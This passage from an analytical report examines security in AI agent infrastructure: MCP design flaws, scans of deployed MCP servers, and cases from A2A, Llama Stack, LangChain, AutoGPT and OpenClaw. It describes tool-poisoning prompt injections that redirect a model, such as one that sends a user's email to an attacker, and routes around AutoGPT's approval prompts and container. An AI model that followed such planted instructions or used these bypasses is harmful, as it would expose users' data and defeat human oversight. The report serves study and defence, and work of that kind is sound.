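Two of OX's other proposals look better. One would let the SDK start only servers described in a fixed file, so outsiders couldn't supply their own commands unless they could change the file. The other would make developers turn on a mode clearly labelled as dangerous before an application could build commands from changing inputs. Some developers would turn it on without thinking, but they would have seen the warning. Both changes would break some existing applications.

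Anthropic is right that no SDK can make an untrusted command safe to run, but OX is also right that the SDKs could make it harder to run one by mistake. After OX's first report, Anthropic changed its documentation to recommend caution with local servers. The specification had already added a safeguard. WorkOS, which sells login software, explains that since November 2025, applications that install local servers must show users what they are installing and get their clear consent. This helps people running servers on their own computers but does little for a company whose web application starts servers on behalf of strangers.

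Hirschberg warns that an AI coding agent can edit the files used by any of these tools after a prompt injection, and the user may never look at the command before it runs. The tools were safe enough when a person edited the files and could check a command before running it. Hirschberg suggests that tools ask for approval again whenever such a file changes, which is also a sensible remedy for changed tool descriptions.

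### What an earlier review would have caught

The mix-up attack is the clearest example of a flaw that an earlier review should have caught. The attack and its defence were both public before MCP existed. MCP's maintainers adopted OAuth two months after the IETF's security guide covered the problem, but they didn't require the issuer check for another 16 months. A reviewer who knew OAuth well would have asked about this check. It's unclear how much harm an earlier review would have prevented, since none of the NSA's examples of real-world problems is a mix-up attack.

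In November 2024, it was obvious without a review that the authorization rules were missing, but a review might have persuaded Anthropic to release only the local version until they were ready. Tool poisoning was also foreseeable, since prompt injection was already well known. A reviewer couldn't have fixed it completely, but could have recommended that hosts ask users for approval again when a tool's description changes.

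Security specialists still disagree about whether the local-server behaviour is a flaw, so an early review would probably have started the same argument sooner. That would have been useful because Anthropic could have chosen a more restrictive default before the release without breaking anyone's application.

A less famous publisher might have exposed fewer people to these problems, but it would probably have received less help finding them. Hirschberg thinks OX put Anthropic in its headline because everyone was writing about the company. Jupyter, a tool that many scientists use to write and run code, has started programs from a similar file since about 2015, and Hirschberg says nobody has ever called that a critical vulnerability.

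## What scans of deployed MCP servers found

Depending on the study, the share of MCP servers with a security problem is about 1, 7, 41, 86 or 92 percent. The figures differ mostly because the researchers examined different servers, counted different things as problems, and divided by different totals.

### Scans of source code

The easiest way to check thousands of servers is static analysis, in which a program searches source code for risky patterns without running it. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 open-source servers for *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, partly from a list that Anthropic maintained but mostly by searching GitHub for code that used MCP's SDKs. They dropped every project with fewer than ten stars, which left 583. A general-purpose scanner found at least one vulnerability in 42 of these, or 7.2 percent. In half of the 42, the problem was a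 password or key left where others could read it.

*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes a similar scan of 222 Python servers, which found weaknesses in 191 (86 percent). Its three scanners reported 15,962 weaknesses in total, an average of 72 per server. With so many per server, the scanners probably flagged many things that Hasan and colleagues' scanner would not have.

Scanners also flag code that isn't vulnerable. Kraishan scanned 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and checked a sample of the findings by hand. Only 7 of the 42 suspected command injections in the sample were real. The scanner had flagged 152 servers for command injection, so the true number was probably closer to 25. After similar corrections for the other kinds of flaw, the estimated share of servers with a serious problem fell from 11.1 percent to about 7.6 percent.

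That is close to Hasan and colleagues' 7.2 percent, but only by coincidence. Most of Kraishan's serious findings were servers open to the network without a login, not exposed passwords. The samples also differed. Half of Kraishan's servers had at most one star, so Hasan and colleagues would have excluded them.

AI systems can search code for less obvious flaws, but they also raise false alarms. Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All* reports that only 4.1 percent of the vulnerabilities AI identified in a Trend Micro search of more than 19,000 repositories were exploitable. For *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 150 of their program's reports in an isolated environment and confirmed 124. Their program checked the AI's suggestions against the code before reporting them, which may explain some of the difference.

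Scanners can also miss flaws that involve more than one tool. Zha and colleagues give the example of a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first tool refuses dangerous commands, such as deleting files, but an attacker can use the second to write the forbidden command into a file, then ask the first to run that file. Neither tool's code calls the other, so a scanner that follows calls through the code finds no connection between them. Almost a third of the program's 27,123 reports concerned combinations like this.

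### One count, three percentages

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 entries from six registries in the summer of 2025 and found 833 vulnerable servers. The 833 came from only four of the registries, and even there Li and Gao's program could extract the tools from only some of the servers, because some links were dead and some of the code was in a form it couldn't read. Dividing 833 by 67,057 therefore doesn't give the share of servers that are vulnerable.

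| What the 833 servers are a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All entries collected | 67,057 | 1.2% |
| Entries in the four registries | 52,539 | 1.6% |
| Entries whose tools the program could extract | 31,058 | 2.7% |

The first two percentages count servers as safe if they could not be scanned, so the third is the best estimate. However, 4 of the 41 flagged servers that Li and Gao checked by hand were false alarms. If the other flagged servers had the same false-alarm rate, the share would be about 2.4 percent. The same server can also appear in several registries, and the rate varied from 1.2 percent in one registry to 4.4 percent in another.

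The choice of denominator matters even more in *My Credentials, Please* (2026), which describes a scan that flagged 2,818 servers for potential vulnerabilities. The paper reports this as 13.4 percent of the 21,097 listings in its catalogue, but it is 66 percent of the 4,292 servers for which the scan returned a result.

### How often scanners found tool poisoning

Hasan and colleagues' other main finding is that 5.5 percent of servers showed signs of tool poisoning, or hidden instructions in a tool's description. This figure came from a different scanner, which took much more work because it had to run each server. They tried it on a random sample of 83 servers. It worked on 73 and flagged four of them. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be from 2 to 13 percent.

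Kraishan found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers. A rate of 5.5 percent would have meant about 790 poisoned servers. Kraishan's scanner looked for openly worded instructions and could have missed disguised ones, but probably not on 790 servers. Padilla tested 414 live servers and classified 47 of them, or 11 percent, as having tool poisoning. But Padilla's tests also looked for tool lists that changed without notice, which can happen in an ordinary update.

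Li and Gao's results suggest another reason for the disagreement. They found 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions, and most were demonstrations of the attack. In five others, the developers seem to have written instructions to the model without realising that this could cause trouble. For instance, the description of a tool for listing emails included an instruction to use another tool afterwards to remove the email from the inbox. A scanner can't easily tell such instructions from an attack.

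Deliberate tool poisoning seems rare in public registries, at least in its obvious forms. Li and Gao also tested the attack on three models from 2024 and 2025, and in most tests the model followed the malicious instructions more often than not.

### Servers that answer without a login

A server's code doesn't show how its operator has configured it, so other researchers contacted live servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP. They sent each of 28,715 candidates the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied as an MCP server should. Of these, 40.6 percent let anyone use their tools, 29.0 percent required a fixed key or token, and 30.5 percent used OAuth.

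Padilla's much higher figure of 91.8 percent is the share of servers without OAuth, including those that keep strangers out by requiring a fixed key. By the same measure, Zhou and colleagues' figure would be about 70 percent.

Padilla also found servers differently, drawing candidates from eleven sources, including package registries, lists of website certificates and internet scans. Over four rounds in July 2026, 640 servers responded correctly, and Padilla tested 414 of them. The tests excluded servers that requested credentials during the opening exchange, as OAuth servers would often do. Many servers with OAuth were therefore removed before Padilla counted how many lacked it. In the only round for which Padilla reports the figure, 106 of 464 servers, or 23 percent, let anyone use their tools.

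An open server may also be harmless. A login would protect nothing on a city transport department's server that gives out bus times, because the timetable is already public. A survey of logins would count that server the same as an open invoice server at the accounting firm, where any stranger could read customers' invoices. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one company had accidentally left an internal server open, which let anyone search more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

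Padilla also checked for more than missing logins and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report to the developers. One server had an SQL injection flaw in its document search. In another, a tool for fetching web pages could reach an internal address where cloud providers keep a machine's credentials. One server can have several vulnerabilities, so the 68 don't amount to 16 percent of the 414 servers. Padilla also counted 687 tools for running system commands without a login, but identified them from their names and descriptions and did not try to break into the machines.

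Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Almost all of the servers had a flaw in how they let new clients register automatically. Some of the flaws would let an attacker take over a user's account. But the 119 were only about 5 percent of the OAuth servers they had found. They considered only servers that advertised automatic registration, and they had to drop 316 of those because strict company access controls kept the researchers out, so the best-protected servers were the least likely to be in the sample.

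### Servers that change or disappear

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6 percent) were gone three days later. This is weak evidence for Padilla's view that developers put servers online without a security review, because some of the missing servers were probably short-lived tests or programs on somebody's laptop, as Padilla also notes. A server that was offline only during the second scan would also count as gone. Only 9 of the 41 servers with the most serious problems disappeared.

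Kraishan's census compared the published versions of 8,900 servers that remained in the public registry and found that 40.6 percent had changed silently, meaning that the server's description or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same. The most common change by far was a new description, which developers often have good reason to write. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying.

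Among servers that changed at all, at least half did so on the day of their first release, so a user's review of such a server could be out of date the same day. The census couldn't count changes to tools' descriptions, the text an attacker would alter in tool poisoning, because the registry doesn't record those descriptions.

Servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. Kraishan suspects both are signs of an immature development process. If so, users could treat frequent silent changes as a warning sign when they can't inspect a server's code.

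*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examines 8,401 projects from six online markets and classifies more than half as abandoned or of little value.

A server can keep its name and reputation after its owner abandons it. Li and Gao found 1,379 registry entries with dead links. In 212 of these cases the owner's GitHub account no longer existed, and GitHub lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days. An attacker who did so could put malicious code at the old address, and the registry would still list it as the original developer's work. Another 304 servers were at risk because their owners had renamed their accounts and left the old names free. Li and Gao don't report that anyone had exploited these openings.

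### Whether the application asks first

The harm a bad server can do also depends on the application that connects to it. MCP doesn't require applications to ask the user before running a tool. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) studied what developers do given that choice. They searched GitHub for applications with at least ten stars that connect to MCP servers, and found 1,723. They developed categories by reading 50 of these, then had an AI model classify the rest. They checked 30 of its classifications by hand and found it was right about 96 percent of the time.

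Only 37.2 percent of the applications asked the user before running a tool, while 77.2 percent let the user turn servers or tools on and off in advance. But 20.0 percent had neither control, so the model could use any tool at any time. Most of those kept a log, which might help someone work out what had gone wrong but wouldn't prevent it.

Ordinary users are probably better protected than these figures suggest. About a tenth of the applications were components that manage servers in the background, where there may be no user to ask for approval. The study also counts an application with a few dozen users the same as one with millions. Li and Gao examined four of the most popular applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, and report that such applications ask for approval by default, although users can turn this off.

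Approval also helps only if people can see what they are approving. In one of Li and Gao's attacks, a malicious tool's description contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker. When the user asked to email a friend, the model used the genuine email tool with the attacker's address. Three of the four applications hid the details of tool calls by default, so the user saw only that the email had been sent.

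### What the scans say about adoption and review

None of these studies recorded whether anyone had reviewed the servers before release. Because a reviewed server can still have a flaw and an unreviewed one may be safe, the percentages are only indirect evidence that adoption outpaced review.

Hasan and colleagues finished collecting their 1,899 servers on 20 March 2025, six days before the MCP specification gained its first authorization rules. Developers had therefore published well over a thousand servers before there were official authorization rules to follow or to review them against. Much of this was small-scale use, though. More than two-thirds of the projects had fewer than ten stars, and many of the servers were presumably for use on one person's computer, where a login matters less.

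Some evidence also suggests that old installations are slow to change. MCP's maintainers replaced the original way of connecting to remote servers in March 2025, but *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that only 27.9 percent of clients had adopted the new one. In Kraishan's census, 44 percent of the servers that still offered the old method had a serious finding, compared with 12 percent of those that used its replacement. Developers who hadn't updated the connection method may have neglected other things too, so the old method probably didn't cause most of these problems.

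The scans provide little evidence about whether Anthropic's name caused the adoption, because every server in them uses Anthropic's protocol, so there is no comparison group.

Hasan and colleagues' sample included 61 official servers, which companies maintain for their own products, and the general scanner found no vulnerabilities in them. If official servers were as likely as the others to have a vulnerability the scanner could detect, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 percent. So a company's name on a server may be a useful guide to how carefully it was written. However, the scanner misses a lot, and Anthropic's own SQLite and Postgres example servers both had injection flaws.

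To judge whether MCP servers are unusually insecure, researchers would need to scan similar services in the same way, such as new web services from the same hosting companies and the same months. If about 40 percent of those also gave strangers access, MCP servers would look like ordinary new software. A rate of only 10 percent would suggest that MCP servers are unusually open, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was the optional login, the rush to build AI products or the publisher's name.

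The comparisons available so far are poor. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 46 percent of Python packages had a vulnerability and 40 percent of npm packages depended on code with a known one. The 7.2 percent figure for MCP servers is much lower, but the earlier studies used different methods, and many of the packages had had years to accumulate known problems. A fair comparison would run the same scanner on MCP servers and on packages of about the same age, size and popularity.

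Padilla compares MCP servers to the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which originally accepted network connections without a login unless their owners changed the settings. Many owners didn't. Padilla blames MCP's open servers on the same kind of default, which makes it easier to put a server online without a login than with one. If that is right, many of these servers would be open no matter who had published the protocol, though a famous publisher may have led more people to set one up.

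## Agent projects compared: famous publishers, unknown publishers, and how fast each spread

MCP came from a well-known company and spread quickly, but the company's name may or may not have contributed. Projects that came from well-known companies and spread slowly, or that spread quickly with no large company behind them, are more informative.

| | Fast adoption | Slower adoption |
|---|---|---|
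| Large, well-known company | MCP | Agent2Agent, Llama Stack |
| No large company | LangChain, AutoGPT, OpenClaw | Most other projects |

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol from Google. LangChain and Meta's Llama Stack are frameworks, or code libraries for building AI applications. AutoGPT and OpenClaw are finished agents that people can install and give tasks to.

This table includes projects whether or not they went wrong, while the SSL and WebSocket cases were included because they did. But the lower right-hand cell represents a huge number of projects that nobody writes about.

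The next table gives the four dates for each project except MCP. Of these projects, only A2A has a protocol design for outsiders to analyse, so for the others "outside analysis" is the date by which outsiders had reported a serious flaw, and "fix" is the date a corrected release came out.

| | Release | Wide adoption | Outside analysis | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | October 2022 | 2023 | By April 2023 | 2023 |
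| AutoGPT | March 2023 | Spring 2023 | By June 2023 | By July 2023 |
| Llama Stack | By September 2024 | Unclear | September 2024 | October 2024 |
| A2A | April 2025 | By April 2026 | May 2025 | March 2026 |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | January 2026 (individuals), March 2026 (companies) | January 2026 | January 2026 |

### A2A: many supporters, slower use

A2A lets agents from different companies give each other work. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do, called an agent card, which other agents read before sending it tasks. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* repeats Google's comparison with a repair shop, where the mechanic uses the diagnostic equipment through MCP and the customer talks to the manager through A2A.

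Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025, according to its *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Google is more famous than Anthropic, and A2A had more than 50 partner organisations at launch, according to Dubach. If announcements of support count as adoption, as they did for MCP, A2A was widely adopted on its first day.

A company can join A2A's list of partners without writing any code. Dubach says the list had passed 150 organisations by July 2025. Nine months later, Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) gave the same figure, so either few others had joined or nobody had updated the count. The announcement also reported production use in several industries and integration with Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud platforms. The Linux Foundation hosts the project and has a reason to present it favourably, but April 2026 is a more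 cautious date for wide adoption than the launch date.

A2A's slower start probably has more to do with its purpose than with its publisher. A developer with one AI application can use MCP to give it access to a folder of files the same day. A2A is useful only when at least two agents need to cooperate, and few companies had even one in production in April 2025. Under Katz and Shapiro's model, A2A would have been worth close to nothing to a buyer without a network of other users.

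IBM is another famous company whose name wasn't enough to sustain its own protocol for communication between agents. The protocol competed with A2A and merged into it in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

Security analysis of A2A came well before much production use, so adoption did not clearly happen before review. In May 2025, academic researchers proposed changes to protect data such as payment details, including short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and explicit user consent. The first stable version, in March 2026, added signed agent cards, which let one agent verify another's identity.

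A2A was still unfinished. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how the cloud data company Eon used it to connect three agents that had to run separately from its main assistant. A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking the question, so an agent with access to customer records couldn't tell from A2A alone whether that person was allowed to see them. Schifter would still choose A2A again, because the alternative was to design a separate interface for each agent.

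### Llama Stack: an early review of a basic mistake

Llama Stack is the least certain entry in the first table. Its GitHub stars rose from about 200 to more than 6,000 within months, which would be strong growth for most projects, but OpenClaw got more than 100,000 in about two months. Stars also don't measure how many companies built products with Llama Stack.

Its documented flaw was a well-known kind of mistake. Llama Stack received data over a network and unpacked it with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions to run during unpacking. Anyone who could send it such data could therefore run code on the server. Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050* describes the same unsafe use of a networking library in several AI frameworks. (CVE is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.)

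Oligo, a security company, reported the flaw to Meta on 29 September 2024. Cyber Florida says Meta replaced pickle with a safer format in version 0.0.41, and GBHackers (2025) reports that this took less than two weeks. That figure doesn't include the time the flaw was in the code before Oligo reported it.

Python's own documentation warns against unpickling untrusted data, so a competent reviewer would have caught this mistake. Meta had a valuable reputation and plenty of engineers who knew the danger, yet the mistake still got into its code. Outsiders found it while the project was fairly small, so the project isn't a good example of adoption before review either.

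### LangChain and AutoGPT: fast without a large company

Harrison Chase, an engineer at a startup, released LangChain in October 2022, and developers quickly adopted it in 2023. It gave them ready-made ways to connect a language model to documents and other programs when many were trying to do this for the first time.

One early LangChain component answered maths questions by having the model write Python code and then running it. A user could word a question so that the model wrote harmful code. The CVE entry for this flaw, from April 2023, covers every version up to 0.0.131, so the flaw had existed for at most about six months.

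Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, released AutoGPT in March 2023. A user gave it a goal, and it used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan steps and carry them out. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for classifying agents, calls AutoGPT the first viral demonstration of an autonomous agent.

AutoGPT ran the model's Python code in a container, an isolated environment meant to keep the code away from the user's other files. According to OSV's *Python code execution sandbox escape in non-docker version in Auto-GPT*, a command added in version 0.4.1 didn't check the file names the model supplied, so the model could overwrite Python files outside its workspace. Version 0.4.3 fixed the flaw.

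Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* describes several weaknesses in AutoGPT. AutoGPT asked users to approve commands, but an attacker could get a malicious command approved by inserting coloured messages into the display. Some users could also lose the container's protection when they restarted AutoGPT. MITRE's *Docker escape in Auto-GPT* (2023) dates the public record of the container flaw to 13 July 2023, about four months after AutoGPT's release. A great many people had tried AutoGPT by then.

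### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can manage email, control a web browser and run commands. Its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, first released it under another name. Willison dates the first commit, or recorded change to the code, to 25 November 2025.

Steinberger had no large company behind him, but he wasn't unknown. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, whose PDF display code was, by his account, on more than a billion devices. In October 2025, six weeks before OpenClaw's first commit, Willison had recommended Steinberger's guide to programming with AI agents. Developers who trusted OpenClaw because of his PDF software were relying on borrowed credibility, while those who had read his guide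 had a more relevant reason to trust it. OpenClaw therefore shows that a project can spread quickly without a large company, but not that its creator's reputation was unimportant.

OpenClaw attracted modest attention for two months, then quickly became popular in late January 2026. Willison reported more than 114,000 GitHub stars around the end of that month and 196,000 by 15 February.

The first serious flaw became public during the same rush. OpenClaw's control page would accept a server's address from a link and immediately send that server the user's access token. OpenClaw also didn't check which website had opened a WebSocket connection to it, a check that browsers leave to the receiving program. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) showed that an attacker could combine these weaknesses to take over a computer when its owner visited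 a malicious web page.

According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026), the fix came out on 30 January, two days before depthfirst published its account. All earlier versions were vulnerable. Depthfirst doesn't say when the mistake entered the code, but it could have been there for at most 66 days.

### Malicious skills

Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. Many come from ClawHub, a public marketplace. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing there required only a file describing the skill and an account more than a week old.

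Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (12 percent) were malicious. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Their documentation included instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. As with postmark-mcp, the attackers used names that other people had made trustworthy. Twenty-nine of the skills had names that imitated ClawHub's own tool, and 17 claimed to work with Google's office services.

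By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's total had risen to 824. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a higher count of at least 1,184 by 5 February, from twelve accounts. The difference may come from definitions or from counting skills that ClawHub had already removed. Either way, the problem was large, and it came more from the marketplace's open publishing rules than from a mistake in OpenClaw's code.

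Thailand's national cyber agency issued a warning within days in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw by state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Several Chinese local governments meanwhile announced plans to build an industry around it.

Large companies were divided too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing a product based on it. Tencent released a version for businesses in March, after both the flaw and the malicious skills were public. By the strict definition of wide adoption, which requires commitments from large independent organisations, OpenClaw was widely adopted after outside analysis, though individuals had rushed to use it before those organisations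 did.

### What the fast projects had in common

MCP, LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenClaw were all free and open, but so were A2A and Llama Stack. Free code may be necessary for this kind of growth, but it can't explain why some of these projects grew faster than others.

Sources disagree about how easy OpenClaw was to install, which weakens easy installation as an explanation for its adoption. Li and colleagues say that people without technical skills could install it and use it through familiar apps, but Willison found its adoption incredible "given the friction involved in setting it up". Both may be partly right, because sending an agent a WhatsApp message is easy once somebody has set it up.

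Immediate usefulness to one person fits the evidence better. A developer could build something with LangChain, or give AutoGPT a task, without waiting for others to adopt it. Thaler and Aboba also found that successful protocols benefit early adopters before others join. But immediate usefulness doesn't explain Llama Stack, which was also useful without a second adopter.

Public enthusiasm clearly mattered for OpenClaw, but its cause is hard to identify. The project gained a skill system and changed its name in late January, just as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became a sensation. Steinberger's name had been on OpenClaw throughout the two quiet months, so it can't explain the timing of the surge. It is similarly hard to credit Anthropic's name for the timing of MCP's revival, which also followed quiet months.

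Little-known developers can also benefit from the names of the models they use. AutoGPT's name included GPT, and OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, after Anthropic's Claude, until Anthropic raised a trademark complaint. People who had never heard of either creator would have recognised the models. But OpenClaw's biggest surge came as it dropped the reference to Claude, and the dispute over the name may have brought it more attention than the name itself did.

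### Whether later backing added a second wave

On 15 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Steinberger. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised him as a "genius with a lot of amazing ideas" and said OpenAI would support an independent foundation for OpenClaw. If a famous company's backing brings in many new users, OpenClaw's growth should have sped up after the announcement.

Growth in stars slowed after the announcement on 15 February. Willison's figures imply about 5,100 new stars a day between the end of January and that date. Li and colleagues give a total of 250,829 stars on 3 March, which implies about 3,400 a day after the announcement. Growth rose to about 4,000 a day over the next three weeks, but Li and colleagues link that rise to enthusiasm in China, where traffic had increased more than fourteenfold in a month. The announcement may still have kept growth from slowing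 further, since viral interest usually fades.

Company backing may have affected the product more than the number of stars. In September, seven months after OpenAI hired Steinberger, Lin (2026) announced a version with stricter boundaries between trusted and untrusted work in *OpenClaw Enterprise*. OpenAI started this version and gave it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA helped develop it. Lin described it as ready only for internal pilots.

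AutoGPT and LangChain can't show whether praise from well-known people speeds adoption. Such people praised many AI projects in 2023, and they tended to notice projects that were already growing. To measure the effect of an endorsement, a researcher would need daily adoption figures from before and after it, and a similar project that nobody famous mentioned for comparison.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

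AutoGPT and LangChain spread without a famous publisher, and AutoGPT did so before outsiders had published its serious flaws. A2A and IBM's protocol had famous publishers but were not adopted quickly. A well-known publisher is therefore neither necessary for adoption before review nor enough to ensure it.

This conclusion is limited, because a famous name could still make rapid adoption much more likely. Suppose famous companies release 50 agent projects and 10 spread quickly, while little-known developers release 50,000 and 100 spread quickly. Little-known developers would then account for 100 of the 110 fast-spreading projects, but a famous company's project would be 100 times as likely to spread quickly (20 percent versus 0.2 percent).

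Even a difference that large wouldn't separate the effect of the publisher's name from the effects of its money, engineers and customers. The table's few projects are enough to refute the claim that only famous publishers cause this problem, but not to measure how much a famous name contributes to it.

### Who adopts, and how long a project lasts

A famous publisher may matter most to cautious organisations. Dubach lists Salesforce, SAP and several large consulting firms among A2A's partners. OpenClaw attracted far more public enthusiasm, yet Lin wrote in September 2026 that most organisations' IT departments banned agents like it by default. Lin was introducing a product meant to solve that problem, but Li and colleagues similarly report that OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars by late April and no customers among the 500 largest American companies.

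The comparison between A2A and OpenClaw has problems. OpenClaw is free, so a company can use it without becoming a customer, and LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI* warns that employees may adopt it whether or not their security chiefs approve. A2A was also designed for businesses and OpenClaw for individuals, which could explain the difference even if Google's name had no effect.

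LangChain's history suggests that a little-known publisher can win over cautious organisations in time. Its makers later released LangGraph, which Li and colleagues report had only about 30,000 stars but was used in production by 400 companies, including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. By then, a company with a support team had replaced the lone developer. If large organisations mainly want somebody to call when things go wrong, a support team could reassure them even without a famous name.

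A famous publisher's name may also help a project survive a slow start. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the project continued for nine more months before its first stable version. In August 2026, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP. With so little early use, a protocol from an unknown developer might well have been abandoned. Steinberger's project, by contrast, was hugely popular, but he still came close to deleting it. Roytburg reports that Steinberger was exhausted and losing up to $10,000 a month before he joined OpenAI.

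A long-lived project still has somebody to publish security fixes, but its users also have more time to build things that later fixes might break. Even famous companies abandon projects, as Google did with Wave.

### Fame also attracts scrutiny

Security researchers began studying OpenClaw soon after it became popular. Koi and depthfirst both published on 1 February 2026, and depthfirst called OpenClaw "the Hottest Agent in Tech". depthfirst learned that someone else had already reported the flaw it found. By 2 February, VirusTotal (2026) had analysed more than 3,016 skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds of them. Unit 42, a security research team, describes other early work by Bitdefender and Trend Micro.

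All this followed the project's popularity, not its publisher's fame. A2A and Llama Stack are better evidence that a publisher's name can attract researchers directly, because outsiders examined both while they still had comparatively few users. Security companies get more publicity from a flaw in Meta's code than from one in an unknown publisher's, and academics can more easily persuade readers that Google's protocol is worth analysing. But these are only two cases, and Oligo was looking at several frameworks with the same weakness.

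Scrutiny also raises the number of reported flaws, so a company that chooses the software with the fewest published vulnerabilities might pick a project that nobody has checked. Li and colleagues found that a public tracker added nine OpenClaw security entries in four days in March, but they caution that this may reflect researchers' interest as much as weak management.

Popularity attracts criminals as well. ThaiCERT dates the first wave of malicious skills from 27 January to 1 February, the same week that the number of users surged and researchers began publishing. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in the two weeks after its report, so publicity didn't stop the attackers, although some of the increase may have come from further scanning.

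A famous name could therefore help most before a project becomes popular. OpenClaw's serious flaw may have been in the code for up to two months while few outsiders were looking, and then tens of thousands of people arrived within days. If Google or Anthropic had released the same program in November, researchers would probably have started looking for flaws that week. They might have found this one before the crowd arrived, although the famous name might also have drawn the crowd in November.

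## Ways to release agent infrastructure, and the evidence for each

OpenClaw had few users for two months before it became popular, and a reviewer could have found its serious flaw in that time. A publisher can deliberately plan such a period. It can also limit who uses the first version, release safer code, or make later repairs easier. Each measure requires the publisher to give up time, users or control, and some have a much better record than others.

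### Attacking the design before release

The IETF has developed TLS, the successor to SSL, in two ways. It published each version up to 1.2, waited for researchers to find attacks, and then patched it. For version 1.3, it welcomed attacks on the drafts and fixed what researchers found before publishing the standard.

Patching TLS after release worked badly. In 2009 researchers found that an attacker could open a connection to a server, send a request, and then splice an honest user's connection onto it, so that the server treated the attacker's request as the user's. The IETF added an extension that tied the two parts together. In 2014 the Triple Handshake attack got around the extension by combining several of the ways TLS can start and resume a connection, because nobody had fully analysed how they interacted.

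Researchers analysed TLS 1.3 early enough to change its design. One team modelled draft 10 in Tamarin, a program for proving protocols secure that can produce an attack if a proof fails. The draft passed, but the team also modelled a feature that the working group was about to add. The feature lets a server check a user's identity after the connection has started, and the team found an attack that defeated the check. The next draft introduced the feature with the fix included.

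This measure directly addresses the second link, because analysis comes before adoption. It also avoids the third, because a flaw that exists only in a draft can be fixed without updating millions of servers.

The comparison with TLS 1.2 makes early analysis look a little better than it is. Tools like Tamarin were much less capable in 2008, when the IETF finished TLS 1.2, so the same review wasn't possible. Years of attacks had also made academics keen to work on TLS 1.3, and they could publish papers about the draft in leading venues. An unknown publisher with a new agent protocol can't expect that much free help, though Google or Anthropic might get some.

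TLS 1.3 went through 28 drafts between April 2014 and August 2018, but old software caused much of the delay. Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that a browser opens a connection by stating the newest version it supports, and the server should reply with the newest version they share. When browsers offered version 1.3, more than 3 percent of servers in many measurements disconnected instead. The designers got around this in draft 16 by moving the new version number to a part of the message that old servers ignored.

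Then Chrome and Firefox switched on TLS 1.3 for some of their users in February 2017. Chrome's connections to Gmail succeeded 98.3 percent of the time with TLS 1.2 but only 92.3 percent with TLS 1.3. The failures were caused by middleboxes, devices that inspect traffic on company and mobile networks. Their makers had assumed that certain details of TLS would never change because those details had always been the same. The designers put back several obsolete fields to make TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2, and the success rate in Chrome's next experiment was 98.8 percent. After both browsers turned on TLS 1.3 by default, its share of connections to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, rose from 0.06 percent to between 5 and 6 percent.

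No mathematical proof would have revealed the middleboxes. The designers needed a trial on real networks as well as the analysis.

Sullivan also describes a low-effort way to keep a protocol repairable, called GREASE. Browsers regularly send made-up options, so a server that can't handle unfamiliar ones fails at once, while its developer is still paying attention. An agent protocol's SDK could do this from the first day. GREASE acts on the third link, though it does less about middleboxes, which it wasn't designed for.

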